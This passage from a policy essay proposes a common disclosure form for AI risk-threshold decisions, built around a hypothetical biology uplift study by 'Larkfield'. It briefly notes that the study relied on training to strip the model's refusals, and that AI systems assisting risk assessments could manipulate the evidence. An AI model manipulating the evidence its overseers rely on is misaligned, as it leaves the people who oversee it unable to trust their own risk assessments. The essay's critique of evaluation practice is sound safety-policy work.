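| Dissent | One of five committee members preferred "cannot rule out", because teams had three weeks and attackers would have months. The chair replied that scores had stopped rising after two weeks |
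| Safeguards relied on | None for this decision. Filters on biology would limit the harm if it is wrong |
| AI's part in the assessment | An older model, Heron 3, sorted the transcripts; staff read 200 of them |
| Outside checks | A biosecurity nonprofit read the full study and agreed with the decision. It did not use the model |
| Withheld, and whether the decision depends on it | Tasks and grading guide (misuse): yes, and the nonprofit saw them. Method of stopping refusals (misuse, help to competitors): yes, and nobody outside saw it |
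| Next review | March 1, 2027, or before any further training in biology |

A reader can quickly see that the missing laboratory test matters less than it first appears, because Larkfield's threshold requires both conditions and the company needs to rule out only one. If a later model matched the specialists at planning, the decision would depend on the laboratory work.

Readers can also use the numbers to work out how close the decision was. With ten teams in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/10), or 0.67 points. The 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors, or 1.4 points, either way. Had the standard deviation been 2, the interval would have run from 0.8 to 4.6, and Larkfield's own rule would not have allowed it to decide "not crossed". The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, because a small or careless study produces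 a wide interval, which makes it harder to classify the model as safe.

The most serious weakness is in the row on withheld information. If the extra training stopped the refusals but also damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the teams with the model would have done badly for a reason that wouldn't apply to an attacker with a better method. Nobody outside Larkfield could check whether this happened, so the most useful request an outsider could make is for Larkfield to show its training method to the nonprofit.

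The row on AI's part in the assessment addresses a problem few current reports cover. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and warns that they could then manipulate the evidence. Larkfield's reliance on an older model is fairly harmless if staff chose the 200 transcripts at random, but not if Heron 3 chose them.

### What a common form would cost

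The most likely failure is that staff who have to complete the same form every few weeks will copy the last one. A dissent row that always reads "none" may mean that nobody asked for objections. Readers can check for copying by looking for text that hasn't changed from model to model. Short forms reduce the risk, because people will take more care over 14 entries than over 140.

A company could also complete every row and still mislead readers. It might set the result that would change its decision so high that no plausible model could reach it. Readers can check for this by comparing that result with the previous model's score and with what experts achieve. The record of dissent is easier to manipulate, because a company can choose committee members who rarely disagree, and people may keep quiet if they expect their objections to be published. Recording the number of dissenters and their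 reasons, but not their names, makes people less likely to keep quiet but doesn't stop a company from choosing agreeable members. Lawyers may also press for vague wording, because a precise entry is easier to prove false under laws such as California's.

Those who know the field best object that standards could fix its practices too early. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that even pressure to follow voluntary standards could obstruct progress while the risks remain poorly understood. He recommends that companies try imperfect practices, notice what fails and revise them, much as they develop products. Their early documents will lack rigour, and he thinks critics should pay more attention to how often companies revise them and whether they list and eventually answer the open questions. Feakins and colleagues, who are much more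 sympathetic to established engineering methods, also reject rigid standards for safety cases, because a safety case has to fit its system and change with it.

Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for strong arguments instead, but admits that one company's idea of a good assessment "may be very different from another's". This flexibility causes problems mainly for readers who have to compare companies.

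A common form can avoid most of this conflict if it fixes the questions and lets developers choose the tests. Larkfield could replace its study of 20 teams with a better method next year and still use the same rows. In line with Karnofsky's advice, the form could also usefully list the open questions from the last record and note which ones the developer has answered.

Some decisions would still not fit the standard record well. Anthropic's dispute with METR concerned the pace of research across a whole company, with several models in use at once, so a row for "model version" would mean little. For that threshold, the record should instead give a date, the models in use and the baseline period.
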